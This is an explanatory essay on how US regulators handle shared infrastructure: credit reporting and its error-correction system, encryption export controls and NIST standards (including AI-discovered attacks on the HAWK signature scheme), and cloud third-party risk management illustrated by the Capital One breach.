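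Lopez complained to only one company, but the collector must inform the other bureaus, so the correction reaches Experian and TransUnion as well. Any bank, employer or landlord that later buys a report on her gets one without the false debt. The regulators of banking, employment and housing do not have to coordinate, or even know about the mistake. Equifax may put the debt back only if the collector certifies that it is complete and accurate, and Equifax must then tell her.

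### Where correction falls short

A correction does not change decisions already made. The bureau tells past recipients of the report about it only if the consumer asks and names them, and it may charge her if she asks more than 30 days after it sends the result. The Act does not require the bank to reconsider the car loan, and the landlord may have let the flat to someone else.

The collector may also confirm its own mistake. If it only checks whether its records show the debt under Lopez's name, they will, and the entry will stay. Lopez could then add a statement to her file, which the bureau may limit to 100 words if it helps her write the statement. In December 2012 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) reported that the national bureaus passed about 85% of disputed items to furnishers, but generally reduced the complaint to a short code and did not forward the documents people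 had mailed. The problem persisted, and in January 2025 the CFPB ordered Equifax to pay $15 million, partly for ignoring consumers' evidence and letting deleted errors return.

She can sue a bureau that fails to investigate her dispute properly, and a furnisher that fails to do so after a bureau forwards it. For a wilful violation she can recover her losses or between $100 and $1,000, plus punitive damages and legal costs. But only public authorities can enforce the furnisher's basic duty to report accurately and the requirement to send an adverse action notice. If a landlord never sends her the notice, she doesn't learn about the error and can't sue the landlord for the omission.

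Other companies may also have a record of the debt. If the collector had sued, a tenant-screening company might have copied the case from court records. After a bureau forwards a dispute, the collector has to send its findings only to the national bureaus it reported the debt to, so Lopez would have to find the screening company and dispute the record again there.

Disputes also cannot fix faults outside the file. For about three weeks in March and April 2022, a coding error at Equifax sent lenders wrong credit scores although the underlying files were correct. Equifax said fewer than 300,000 people had their scores change by 25 points or more. This was a common-cause failure because many lenders relied on the same faulty calculation. An applicant checking her file would have found nothing to dispute, and a single lender would have seen only a few odd scores. Equifax, or an examiner inside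 the company, had a much better chance of catching the error.

### From lawsuits to examinations

For most of the Act's history, no federal agency had such an examiner. Enforcement was split by industry. Banking agencies enforced the Act against banks, the credit union regulator against credit unions, the Department of Transportation against airlines, and the Department of Agriculture against livestock markets and meatpackers. The FTC covered everyone else, including retailers, most employers and the credit bureaus themselves. All these agencies applied the same statute, which reduced the risk of contradictory rules.

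The FTC could demand documents, call witnesses and sue, but it had no power to routinely inspect credit bureaus, so it usually had to wait for signs of trouble. Bank examiners could check how a bank used credit reports, but they couldn't follow a suspicious entry back to the bureau.

The financial reform law of 2010 moved most of the rule-writing to the new CFPB and let it examine the larger companies in consumer finance, while the FTC kept its power to sue. From 30 September 2012, the CFPB could examine any company that earned more than $7 million a year from consumer reporting, which covered about 30 firms with roughly 94% of the market's revenue.

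Examiners could now ask how a bureau matched debts to people without waiting for a complaint. In March 2017 the CFPB reported that one or more bureaus had had no procedures for testing finished reports for accuracy. It had told them to introduce such checks and to monitor furnishers more closely. Nobody measured error rates before and after these procedural changes, so their effect on consumers is unknown. The record of the examinations has also become harder to consult, because the CFPB removed supervisory reports from its website in 2026 (Berry, *In ongoing records purge, CFPB deletes supervisory reports*, American Banker, 2026).

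### How accurate are the files?

The best evidence comes from a study that Congress ordered in 2003. Participants identified possible errors in their credit reports (FTC, 2013). The researchers sent those reports to Fair Isaac, which produces the widely used FICO score, to find out how much the errors mattered. Participants then disputed the entries through the ordinary process, and the researchers compared the new reports and scores with the old ones.

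In the study, 1,001 volunteers checked their reports from the three national bureaus with help from a study associate. About 26% found at least one error that might affect their score, and 5% had errors that could lead to worse terms on loans or insurance, according to a law firm's summary, Hunton's *FTC Study Reports on Inaccuracies in Consumer Credit Reports* (2013). One in five had a bureau correct an error after a dispute, according to insideARM's *Follow-up study on credit report accuracy*. If the 5% rate held for everyone with a credit file, about 10 million Americans had errors that serious.

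The dispute process worked reasonably well here, since more than three-quarters of the people who alleged a significant error got a correction. It may work less well for most people, who don't have the expert help these volunteers had. The count of confirmed errors is also inexact. It misses real errors where a bureau wrongly rejected the dispute, and it can include accurate debts where a furnisher didn't reply in time, because bureaus must delete information that nobody can verify.

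The industry reads the same study more favourably. The Consumer Data Industry Association, which represents the bureaus, says on the CDIA website that "just" 5% of consumers had errors that could cost them money. Slides from 2013 on the Utah Legislature website give the share of reports, instead of people, that are materially accurate, which is 97.8%. Both figures are right. If 2.2% of reports had serious errors, each person had three reports, and errors struck them independently, about 6.5% of people would have at least one seriously wrong report. The measured 5% is a little lower, as expected if some false entries reach more than one bureau. The per-person figure seems more useful, because an applicant rarely chooses which bureau a lender will ask.

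CDIA also points to two studies by PERC, a research group. The first, which the industry funded, put the share of reports with serious errors below 1%. It relied on consumers' disputes in much the same way, so the true share is probably in the low single digits of percent.

The FTC later followed up with 121 participants whose disputes had not been resolved in their favor, and 84 still believed that their reports contained an error. The other 37 now accepted the original entry, which shows that consumers are sometimes mistaken. Later figures are less reliable. In 2021 the campaign group Consumer Reports asked nearly 6,000 volunteers to check their reports, and 34% found at least one error, mostly in personal details such as addresses. The volunteers were self-selected, and nobody verified the errors.

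This evidence can't show what the Act itself achieved, because researchers have no comparable measure from before 1970 and no similar country without such a law. The studies do suggest that serious errors still affect millions of people, and that consumers who persist can usually get them fixed.

### The Equifax breach

Equifax announced on 7 September 2017 that hackers had stolen personal data, and the number of victims eventually reached about 147 million. For most of them, the data included names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers. The attackers got in through the website where consumers dispute errors in their files. The site used a free software component with a known flaw, and the component's maintainers had published a fix in March. Equifax did not install the fix there, and the attackers had access from mid-May to the end of July.

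Hardly any of the victims had chosen to deal with Equifax. The harm also spread well beyond Equifax, because lenders, phone companies and government offices use the same details to check people's identities.

The breach exposed a gap between two regulators. The Gramm–Leach–Bliley Act of 1999 requires financial companies to protect customers' data, and bank examiners check that banks comply. The FTC enforced this requirement for credit bureaus but had no power to examine them. The CFPB could examine the bureaus, but Congress had not given it authority over the Act's data-security provision. As a result, in 2017 no federal agency was routinely inspecting the security of three companies that held files on most American adults. Similarly, the CFPB writes most of the rules under the credit reporting law, but not those on identity-theft warning signs, which other agencies write jointly, or on the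 disposal of records.

Richard Smith, who resigned as chief executive after the breach, told Congress that an employee had failed to pass on the order to install the fix and that a later scan missed the flaw. That explanation seems incomplete, because Equifax had also let a security certificate expire, which left its equipment unable to inspect encrypted traffic while the attackers copied data. A routine examination might well have found the expired certificate. A House committee concluded in 2018 that the breach was entirely preventable, which Equifax disputed.

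In July 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with the FTC, the CFPB and most states. The $100 million federal penalty went to the CFPB, because the FTC could not seek a fine for a first violation of the data-security rule. The CFPB also began examining some bureaus' security under its general powers, which filled part of the gap without a change in the law. Congress made it free for consumers to freeze their files, which stops most new lenders from seeing them. A freeze makes stolen details less useful to thieves, but it leaves the people whose data Equifax lost to protect themselves.

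### The CFPB in 2026

That supervision has since shrunk sharply. In its April 2025 priorities, the CFPB told staff to conduct fewer examinations, defer to the states and shift their focus from nonbanks to banks, according to Fox Rothschild's *The GAO Report on the CFPB Reorganization*. Credit bureaus are nonbanks, so this directs attention away from them.

GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, published on 1 December 2026, measures the decline across all the markets the agency covers:

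| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Staff | Down almost 40% between January 2025 and July 2026 |
| Examinations under way | 83% closed |
| Enforcement cases | 57% dismissed or withdrawn |
| New enforcement cases under the new priorities | One, against 8 to 56 a year before |

The CFPB told GAO that it wanted to reduce the burden on companies and respect the limits of its authority. A further plan would cut its staff from 1,174 to 556, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Court declines to consider request to cut CFPB workforce* (2026). In July a federal judge put mass layoffs on hold until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*, 2026). The CFPB also dropped six credit reporting enforcement matters in 2025, according to *Credit Reporting*, the law firm Goodwin's annual review.

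Complaints rose, however. The CFPB received more than 150,000 about credit or consumer reporting in 2019. In 2025 it received about 5.8 million, or 88% of all its complaints, according to Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026). The CFPB attributes the rise partly to firms that charge people to "repair" their credit and file complaints in bulk, sometimes against accurate entries. It also cites social media influencers and AI tools that submit complaints on people's behalf. The nearly fortyfold increase is therefore not a reliable measure of how much the quality of reports changed.

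It is unclear how much of the rise is spurious. *CFPB dodges GAO questions about data reliability, complaint database* (Bracken, 2026) reports that when GAO asked the CFPB how it maintains and analyses the data, the agency referred it to published information. The CFPB's general counsel called the reliability concern "a non-existent issue". GAO could not verify the claims about abuse, but it judged the data good enough to describe trends.

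The bureaus' responses are equally hard to interpret. The CFPB counted 1.3 million complaints that they closed with a correction or similar relief in 2024, and 2.1 million in 2025. But ProPublica (2026) found that TransUnion and Experian had sharply reduced the share of complaints they resolved in consumers' favour, and that TransUnion was granting relief about half as often by October 2025. Both can be true because the total number of complaints grew so quickly.

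The bureaus told ProPublica that many complaints are illegitimate. More illegitimate complaints would lower the rate even if the bureaus handled each one as before. But that doesn't easily explain why the rate fell sharply at only two of the three bureaus, although the CFPB has found that companies used the category "closed with non-monetary relief" differently. Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center, which is suing over the cuts, thinks the bureaus make an effort only when a lawsuit or a regulator forces them to.

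The industry's other argument is procedural. The Act sends disputes to the bureaus first, and an industry representative told National Mortgage News (*CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes*) that the CFPB should redirect people who use its complaint website to the bureaus. The CFPB has largely agreed, and now tells consumers to exhaust their dispute rights with the bureaus before they complain to it. This is a fair reading of the statute, but it sends some people back to the process whose failures led them to complain.

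In the summer of 2026 the CFPB also stopped publishing consumers' written accounts of their complaints, calling them misleading. Those accounts had let outsiders notice when people in different states, turned down by different firms, described the same fault at the same bureau.

State attorneys general can still sue under the Act, and the CFPB says that it will step back where states have ample authority. GAO noted that the CFPB has not defined what that means and has stopped taking part in joint examinations with states. States are also limited in writing stronger laws, because the Act overrides state law on several subjects, including most of the duties of furnishers. The CFPB has concluded that the Act also overrides recent state laws that keep medical debts off credit reports, and Goodwin (2026) expects opponents to challenge that position in court.

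## Encryption: control at the source, then public standards

US credit law applies to information in whichever industry uses it, but with encryption the US government started with the suppliers. Until the end of the 1990s it restricted which encryption products American companies could sell abroad, and for a few years it also promoted a design whose keys it would hold. Both policies had failed by 2000, and public standards that any regulator could cite replaced them.

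### Licences and key lengths

Until 1996, US law classified most encryption software as a munition, on the same list as tanks and missiles. Companies needed a licence from the State Department to sell it abroad. The department consulted the National Security Agency (NSA), which had an interest in limiting exports of strong encryption because it reads foreign communications.

Officials mostly judged the strength of encryption by key length. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. After a 1992 deal with the software industry, companies could easily export certain products with 40-bit keys. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys, and 2⁸⁸ times as many 128-bit keys. In August 1995 a French student found the 40-bit key to a message encrypted with Netscape's web browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations and two larger machines.

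Netscape therefore offered a browser with strong encryption in the United States and one with weak encryption abroad. Many Americans also used the weak version because they had to prove they were eligible to download the strong one. The State Department made exceptions, routinely licensing 56-bit encryption for banks. The licensing office thus decided which industries deserved protection, though it had no particular expertise in this.

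### The Clipper chip

The White House announced the Clipper chip in April 1993 as a way to give telephone users strong encryption without shutting out the police. It worked as follows:

1. Each chip had its own permanent key. The government kept a copy in two halves, one at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, and the other at a Treasury office.
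2. When someone made an encrypted call, the phone also transmitted a block of data that identified the chip.
3. An investigator with legal authority for a wiretap could send the chip's identity to both offices, combine the two halves of the key and decrypt the call.

NIST made the design a federal standard in February 1994, although nearly all of the 300 or so public comments opposed it. Private buyers did not have to use it. The NSA had designed the cipher and kept it secret, so buyers had to trust the agency and five outside experts whom the government had allowed to review it. Later that year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a caller could defeat the wiretap but keep the encryption by sending a false block of data. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone to which the U.S. government held the keys, and the Justice Department was the only large buyer.

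### Why the controls gave way

Foreign supply undermined the purpose of the licences. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries, of which at least 167 used strong methods. American software also spread overseas soon after the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free email encryption program, in 1991. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996.

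The rules were also hard to defend in court. In 1994 the State Department decided that a textbook containing encryption programs could be exported without a licence, but that a disk with the same programs needed one. Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program as a graduate student, sued for the right to publish it. A federal judge, and then an appeals court in May 1999, held that the program's source code was speech and that the licensing scheme restrained it unlawfully. The appeals court withdrew its ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing.

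Meanwhile, online shops and banks needed encryption that customers in other countries would trust. In late 1996 President Clinton moved export controls on commercial encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. For two years companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. By 1999 more than half the House of Representatives was sponsoring a bill to loosen the controls.

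In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies sell encryption of any strength to private customers in most countries after a single technical review. Exporters still have some classification and reporting duties. The pressures built up together, so nobody can be certain which was decisive. Foreign supply was probably the most fundamental, since a licence can't keep a product from customers who can buy it elsewhere. The court cases never produced a final ruling, but the risk of losing one must have mattered.

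### Weak encryption that outlived the rules

Engineers had built the weak export modes into the protocol that secures websites so that American and exported software could communicate. After 2000 those modes had no further use, but nobody had a duty to remove them. In March 2015 researchers showed that an attacker sitting between a browser and a website could trick both into using a weak mode. An internet scan found that 36.7% of secure web servers with certificates that browsers trusted still accepted export-grade encryption, including the server for the NSA's public website.

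Two months later another team reported a related problem in another export mode. Of the servers that still accepted it, 82% used the same published number in their calculations. After a week of computing on that number, the team could break individual connections in about a minute, which put about 7% of the million most popular secure sites at risk. This was a potential common-cause failure across otherwise unconnected shops, banks and government offices.

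The scans showed exposure, though researchers did not find victims. Browser makers and website operators soon fixed most of the vulnerabilities. But a policy meant to let the NSA read foreign traffic had left Americans exposed for 15 years after the government abandoned it.

### Open competitions

While the Commerce Department was still licensing encryption exports, NIST held a competition, open to anyone in the world, to replace the Data Encryption Standard of 1977, whose 56-bit key was too short. Entrants had to publish their designs in full and give up royalties if they won. NIST accepted 15 candidates in 1998, and the entrants and other cryptographers spent two years attacking them. In October 2000 NIST chose a design by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001.

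Cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the full version of AES has withstood every significant attack so far, including a good deal of non-public testing by the NSA. A study commissioned by NIST estimated the economic benefit of AES at $250 billion or more over 20 years. That figure is extrapolated from a survey and is rough at best, but AES is indisputably in near-universal use.

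NIST started a second contest in 2016 because a large enough quantum computer could break the public-key methods that let strangers agree on a key over the internet or sign a document digitally. It accepted 69 proposals for replacements and published the first three standards in August 2024. The attacks on these proposals were the most useful part of the contest. One proposal, SIKE, survived several rounds before researchers broke it completely in an hour on a laptop. In a message to the field, *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, Yi-Kai Liu (2025) of NIST encouraged more such attacks and said that earlier ones had helped NIST choose among schemes and correct design mistakes.

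### Testing the products

A good cipher doesn't protect data if a programmer implements it badly. Since 1995 NIST and its Canadian counterpart have therefore run a validation programme under a standard called FIPS 140. As with electrical products, private laboratories do the testing. The manufacturer hires an accredited one to check the part of the product that performs the encryption, and government staff review its report before they issue a certificate. The lowest of the four levels covers ordinary software, while the highest requires hardware that erases its keys when it detects physical tampering.

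Laboratories found security flaws in about half of the 164 products covered by an early NIST review, and manufacturers could correct them before certification. The review can't show how many flaws the laboratories missed.

Federal agencies must use validated encryption products to protect sensitive unclassified data. NIST has no power over hospitals, shops or private banks, so the standard reached them in other ways.

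### A legal reward for encryption

In health care, the most important incentive to encrypt was the duty to report breaches. A 2009 law requires hospitals, insurers and their suppliers to report breaches of patient information only when the information was "unsecured." The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) then published guidance on what counts as secured. Stored data qualify if their encryption is consistent with a NIST guide, and data in transit qualify if their encryption follows other NIST guides or uses a method validated under FIPS 140. In both cases, the key must not have leaked with the data.

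Suppose two hospitals each lose a laptop holding 10,000 patient records. The first hospital didn't encrypt the disk, so it must write to all 10,000 patients within 60 days and inform HHS and local news organisations. HHS lists the breach on a public website and opens an investigation. The second hospital doesn't have to notify anyone, because it encrypted its disk as the guidance describes and kept the key elsewhere.

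Other regulators have written similar rules for the people and firms they oversee:

| Rule | Whom it binds | What encryption earns | How the rule defines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHS breach rule | Hospitals, insurers and their suppliers | No breach notices | NIST guides and FIPS 140 |
| FTC health breach rule | Health apps and similar services outside the HHS rule | No breach notices | The same HHS guidance |
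| FTC data-security rule | Nonbank financial firms, including credit bureaus | No breach report to the FTC | "Current cryptographic standards" |
| California's breach law | Almost any business with data on Californians | No notice to individuals | Methods the field generally accepts |
| EU and UK data protection law | Almost any organisation | No notice to individuals, though the authority may still need one | No named standard |

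None of these authorities supervises the companies that make encryption products, and most have never had to assess a cipher. A software maker that meets NIST's standard can sell the same product to a clinic and a mortgage broker, and each customer gets a legal advantage under its own sector's rule. Customers therefore choose encryption out of self-interest, and regulators need few inspectors to promote it.

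It is harder to say how much the reward changed behaviour. Lost and stolen devices were the leading cause of large health breaches in the rule's first years, whereas HHS attributed 79% of the large breaches reported in 2023 to hacking. This shift is consistent with hospitals encrypting their laptops, but hacking also rose sharply for other reasons. Hospitals don't report the loss of an encrypted laptop either, so better protection and fewer thefts look the same in the public figures. Using data from before the 2009 rule, the economists Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker found no fall in publicised data losses at American hospitals that used encryption software. Losses from internal fraud and missing equipment rose, perhaps because staff became less careful.

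Encryption also does nothing against an intruder who logs in with a stolen password, because the system decrypts records for them as it would for a doctor. In a breach discovered in 2015, hackers used employees' credentials to take data on almost 79 million people from the insurer Anthem. Anthem had not encrypted the database, but encryption would probably not have stopped the hackers.

### Slow certificates

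Manufacturers change their software far more often than NIST can certify it. In recent years they have often waited more than a year for a certificate after the laboratory finished its work. In 2024 NIST began to issue interim certificates, valid for two years instead of five, to shorten the queue. It also decided to move the remaining certificates under the 2001 version of FIPS 140 to a historical list on 21 September 2026, which pushed many manufacturers to reapply at about the same time.

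Delays in certification can make users less safe. A certificate covers one version of a product, so a company that fixes a flaw may need a new review. Until that review is done, a federal buyer may have to choose between a certified product with a known flaw and a fixed one without a certificate. NIST has added a faster route for security fixes, which helps with small changes.

Certification can also give buyers false confidence. In 2017 researchers found that a code library from the chipmaker Infineon produced weak keys, although some products that used it had passed FIPS 140 and a European certification scheme. Chips with the library were in laptops, security tokens and national identity cards, and Estonia suspended the digital certificates on about 760,000 cards. Certification encouraged many buyers to rely on the same component without checking it themselves, though it had not caused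 the flaw.

### A standard that people stopped trusting

Encryption depends on numbers that an attacker can't predict. In 2006 NIST recommended four methods of generating them, one of which came from the NSA. The next year two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen certain constants in the NSA's method could have kept a secret that let them predict its output. NIST left the method in place. In September 2013 newspapers reported, based on documents from former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the agency had worked to weaken an encryption standard. NIST promptly told people to stop using the method and withdrew it in 2014. No public evidence proves that the NSA kept the secret, but most cryptographers now suspect that it did.

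Validation had missed even an obvious defect in one implementation of the same method. In December 2013 the developers of OpenSSL, a free code library used across much of the internet, revealed that their certified version of the generator had never worked. Laboratories had tested it and no user had complained. The developers decided not to repair it, because any change would have required further expensive testing of a method that nobody should use.

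Someone other than its designer can also exploit a deliberate weakness. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Outside researchers concluded that an intruder had replaced a constant in the same kind of generator, apparently to decrypt customers' traffic.

An outside review in 2014 advised NIST to hire more cryptographers and depend less on the NSA, which the law still requires it to consult. NIST published principles for a more open process in 2016. Suspicion of the NSA persisted, and in 2018 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) dropped two NSA ciphers after experts from several allied countries objected.

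The open process deserves only part of the credit, because publication let two outsiders spot the problem within about a year, but NIST, which had the authority to act, took six more years to respond to their warning.

### HAWK and the cost of finding flaws

In May, NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) listed a scheme called HAWK among those still in its contest for additional signature methods. On 28 July the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much faster way to attack HAWK. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review over two years. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, with guidance from one researcher who was not a specialist in the field.

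The attack roughly halves HAWK's effective key length. Larger keys could restore the security, but HAWK's main attraction was its small size and speed. Anthropic had told the designers in June and coordinated the announcement with them. According to Qtonic Quantum (2026), a security firm, another cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours, and the HAWK team withdrew roughly 17 hours after the public post. NIST's contest page, *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, now records the withdrawal.

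Public review succeeded here, since nobody had deployed HAWK. But the attack also suggests that earlier human review was less thorough than it seemed. Green points out that the attack combined well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before, and thinks too few people have studied the hard problems behind public-key encryption to be sure they are safe.

Checking a proposed attack may now take longer than finding one. The HAWK attack was easy to confirm because anyone could run the code against a weakened version. Anthropic also reported a faster attack on AES reduced to 7 of its usual 10 rounds, which poses no practical threat. The model produced that attack in a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident it was correct. NIST's reviewers already struggle with the queue for product certificates, and they could face a similar backlog of proposed attacks.

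### December 2026: the NSA's request

At the start of December Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematical structures behind the two main post-quantum standards of 2024. The method does not break the standards in practice, but the company said it was "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Because both standards rely on lattices, they could fail together. The eight remaining candidates in the signature contest all use other kinds of mathematics, and according to NIST (2026), a winner would add to the existing methods.

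On 2 December the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed separate discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. They did not describe an immediate and widespread threat. The NSA told operators of classified and military networks to find and remove several older methods, some of which also secure ordinary websites, but did not say that anyone had broken them. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) adds that the agency left the lattice standards unchanged. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) describes a statement in which eight technology companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, backed a faster move to the new standards.

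Government purchasing gives the standards some force. From 1 January 2027, new equipment for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods. An executive order from June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2030 to protect the keys of their most important systems, and until 2031 to replace their digital signatures. Matishak and Martin put the final deadline for everything else at 2035, while Otto puts it at 2030. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations with sensitive data to hurry, but advised most users to take a "measured approach".

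In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had reported them to the government (Anthropic, 2026). The findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies have restricted access to the findings, will not publish their methods and plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. They also argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

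The statement did not mention a pause, but *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had asked the laboratories for one. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them complied. A Reuters report the next day, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused. The NSA is also considering security clearances for sensitive work, a right to see significant findings first, and limits on what commercial users can do with the models. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

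This comes close to a return to control at the source, and the old objection still applies. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," the security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters. One of the unnamed sources cited estimates that Chinese models are about 90 days behind American ones. If that is right, the pause can gain a few months at most, but the federal deadlines for replacing vulnerable encryption are at least three years away.

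But the case for delay is stronger than it was in the 1990s. Export controls kept ordinary users from getting protection, while holding back an attack gives them time to switch to other encryption. Intelligence officials also worry that China could steal the laboratories' work, and a pause would leave less to steal. A short pause with a published end date and a named authority would be easier to defend than the present arrangement, which VandeHei compares to "a secret regulatory regime".

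Secrecy creates a problem for sector regulators. People can apply HHS's rule only if they know which encryption is still sound, but the public notices do not identify the weakened methods. The NSA also warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. If someone copies a hospital's properly encrypted records today, the hospital does not have to notify its patients, and the rule makes no provision for what happens if the thief later becomes able to read them.

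## Cloud computing: making each customer answer for its supplier

When a bank moves its records onto Amazon's computers, its regulators still deal mostly with the bank. They expect the bank to check Amazon, write protections into the contract and keep monitoring it afterwards. If something goes wrong, they penalise the bank. Sector regulators treat most shared suppliers this way because it requires no new powers or agreement with other regulators.

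This duty to vet, contract with and monitor suppliers is called third-party risk management, and American bank supervisors have spelled it out in detail. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, while the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) split the state-chartered ones. The three agencies replaced their separate advice with the *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023). It covers almost any business arrangement, and banks are supposed to give most attention to activities whose failure would seriously harm them or their customers.

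### The five steps

Take a bank with 80 employees that wants to rent cloud servers for its loan application system. The guidance would lead it through five stages:

1. Planning. The bank works out what it gains, what could go wrong, and how it would move the system elsewhere if the arrangement failed.
2. Due diligence. It looks into the provider's finances, experience, security, backup plans and subcontractors. It may use an outside auditor's report on the provider's controls.
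3. Contract. It negotiates for service levels, prompt notice of security breaches, a right to audit, limits on subcontracting and the return of its data. The contract should also state that bank supervisors may examine the work.
4. Monitoring. It reads performance and audit reports, tests its own controls and watches for changes, such as a new subcontractor.
5. Exit. When the relationship ends, it moves the system to another provider or back in-house, and makes sure that no data stays behind.

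A bank remains as responsible for work it gives to a supplier as if it had done the work itself. The guidance is not binding, but it describes how a bank can meet binding duties, such as the federal standards for protecting customer data.

Banks show the guidance to reluctant suppliers to explain why they need certain information, according to the Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management Observations and Recommendations for Federal Banking Agencies* (2026), a report by four bank and fintech trade groups. The agencies may not have planned this use, but it gives the guidance some influence on companies they did not address.

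### Who secures what

Cloud contracts divide the work of security between provider and customer under what the industry calls the shared responsibility model. The division depends on how much the customer rents. It usually looks like this:

| Task | Rented machines | Rented platform for the customer's own software | Finished software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard the buildings and hardware | Provider | Provider | Provider |
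| Update the operating system | Customer | Provider | Provider |
| Write and fix the application | Customer | Customer | Provider |
| Decide who may see which data | Customer | Customer | Customer |

Much of the trouble arises in the bottom row. *The Financial Services Sector's Adoption of Cloud Services*, a U.S. Treasury report from February 2023, attributed many security incidents to customers who had set up their cloud services wrongly. Staff who know general computer security may not know a particular cloud, and skills learned on one provider's system do not fully carry over to another's. Some firms also told Treasury that features did not always work as the provider had documented.

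### The Capital One breach

Capital One, a large American bank, began moving its systems to Amazon's cloud around 2015. In March 2019 Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, copied data on about 106 million people who held or had applied for the bank's credit cards. Thompson found a misconfigured firewall on a server that the bank rented and made the firewall forward a request to an internal Amazon service that gives temporary credentials to the servers in a customer's account. The firewall's credentials let Thompson list and read far more files than a firewall needs. Capital One had encrypted the data, but the same access let Thompson decrypt it. The bank learned of the theft in July from an outsider's emailed tip.

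In August 2020 the OCC fined Capital One's bank $80 million. It found that the bank had not properly assessed the risks before moving to the cloud and had weak network security controls, among other failures, according to Fox Rothschild's *Capital One Fined $80M for Shoddy Public Cloud Security* (2020). The bank's internal auditors had missed "numerous weaknesses", according to Fortune's *Capital One is fined $80 million for huge data breach* (2020). The OCC based the fine on the binding standards on information security. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb called it the first significant penalty on a bank over a data breach in *OCC Imposes $80 Million Penalty in Connection With Bank Data Breach* (2020). The fine equalled about one day of Capital One's revenue. The Federal Reserve separately ordered the parent company to improve its risk management.

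The regulators could deal with everything on the customer's side of the table above. Capital One had chosen the firewall's settings and permissions, so they could make it fix those, along with the audits that should have caught the errors. Other banks could read the order and check their own systems for the same errors.

Neither regulator's order named Amazon, which maintained that its service had worked as designed. That was fair as to the immediate cause, but the design let one customer's mistake lead to a much larger theft. Thompson had scanned for other Amazon customers with similar errors, and prosecutors counted more than 30 other victims. In November 2019 Amazon released a version of the credentials service that blocks most requests of this kind, but it left customers to decide whether to switch. Changing Amazon's default settings would have protected people whose data was held by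 firms in any industry, while an order to Capital One could protect only that bank's customers. The OCC's penalty gave Amazon no direct reason to change those defaults.

### Health data: the provider is bound too

American health law goes further, because the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) binds hospitals, clinics and insurers as well as their "business associates", the companies that handle patient data for them. A hospital must sign a contract with each business associate before handing over the data. Since Congress strengthened the law in 2009, business associates have also been directly liable for certain violations, according to JD Supra's *HHS Publishes New Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing*. The duties extend to subcontractors, so if a billing company stores a hospital's records with a cloud provider, that provider also becomes a business associate.

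Cloud companies had argued that HIPAA, the health privacy law, should not cover them if they stored only encrypted records and had no key. HHS, the federal health department, rejected this in October 2016, as Hogan Lovells' *New HHS guidance makes clear HIPAA applies in the cloud* explains. HHS reasoned that encryption stops the provider from reading the records but does not meet the law's other requirements. A provider without a key can still lose the only copy in a fire, or leave a hospital without its records during an outage.

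HHS can therefore take action against either party. In 2016 Oregon Health & Science University paid $2.7 million to settle a case over several failings, including storing data on more than 3,000 people with a cloud provider without the required contract. In 2023 MedEvolve, a software company that served medical practices, paid $350,000 after it left a server with data on about 230,000 patients open to the internet.

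Direct liability has its own limits. HHS mostly acts after a breach or a complaint, and its 2016 and 2017 audits covered only 41 business associates. The law also gives a hospital no right to inspect its cloud provider, so the hospital has to negotiate for one, as a bank does. The provider's duties also depend on whose data it holds. The same company, with the same machines and staff, owes direct duties to HHS for a clinic's records but generally none to the OCC for a lender's.

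### Why the approach strains

Treasury's report is the fullest official account of how third-party risk management works with very large suppliers. Treasury consulted banks, insurers, cloud companies and others, together with a working group of ten financial regulatory organisations. The report's findings come mostly from interviews with these groups, so they describe the difficulties well but don't show how common each one is.

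Small customers have little bargaining power. Three companies had about two-thirds of the world market for rented computing infrastructure in 2021, and firms of every size told Treasury that negotiating with them was hard. Early customers had particular trouble getting audit rights and protection against termination without notice. Large banks won a few special terms. Some firms also could not get information they wanted, such as details of the provider's subcontractors, the dependencies between its services and the causes of past outages.

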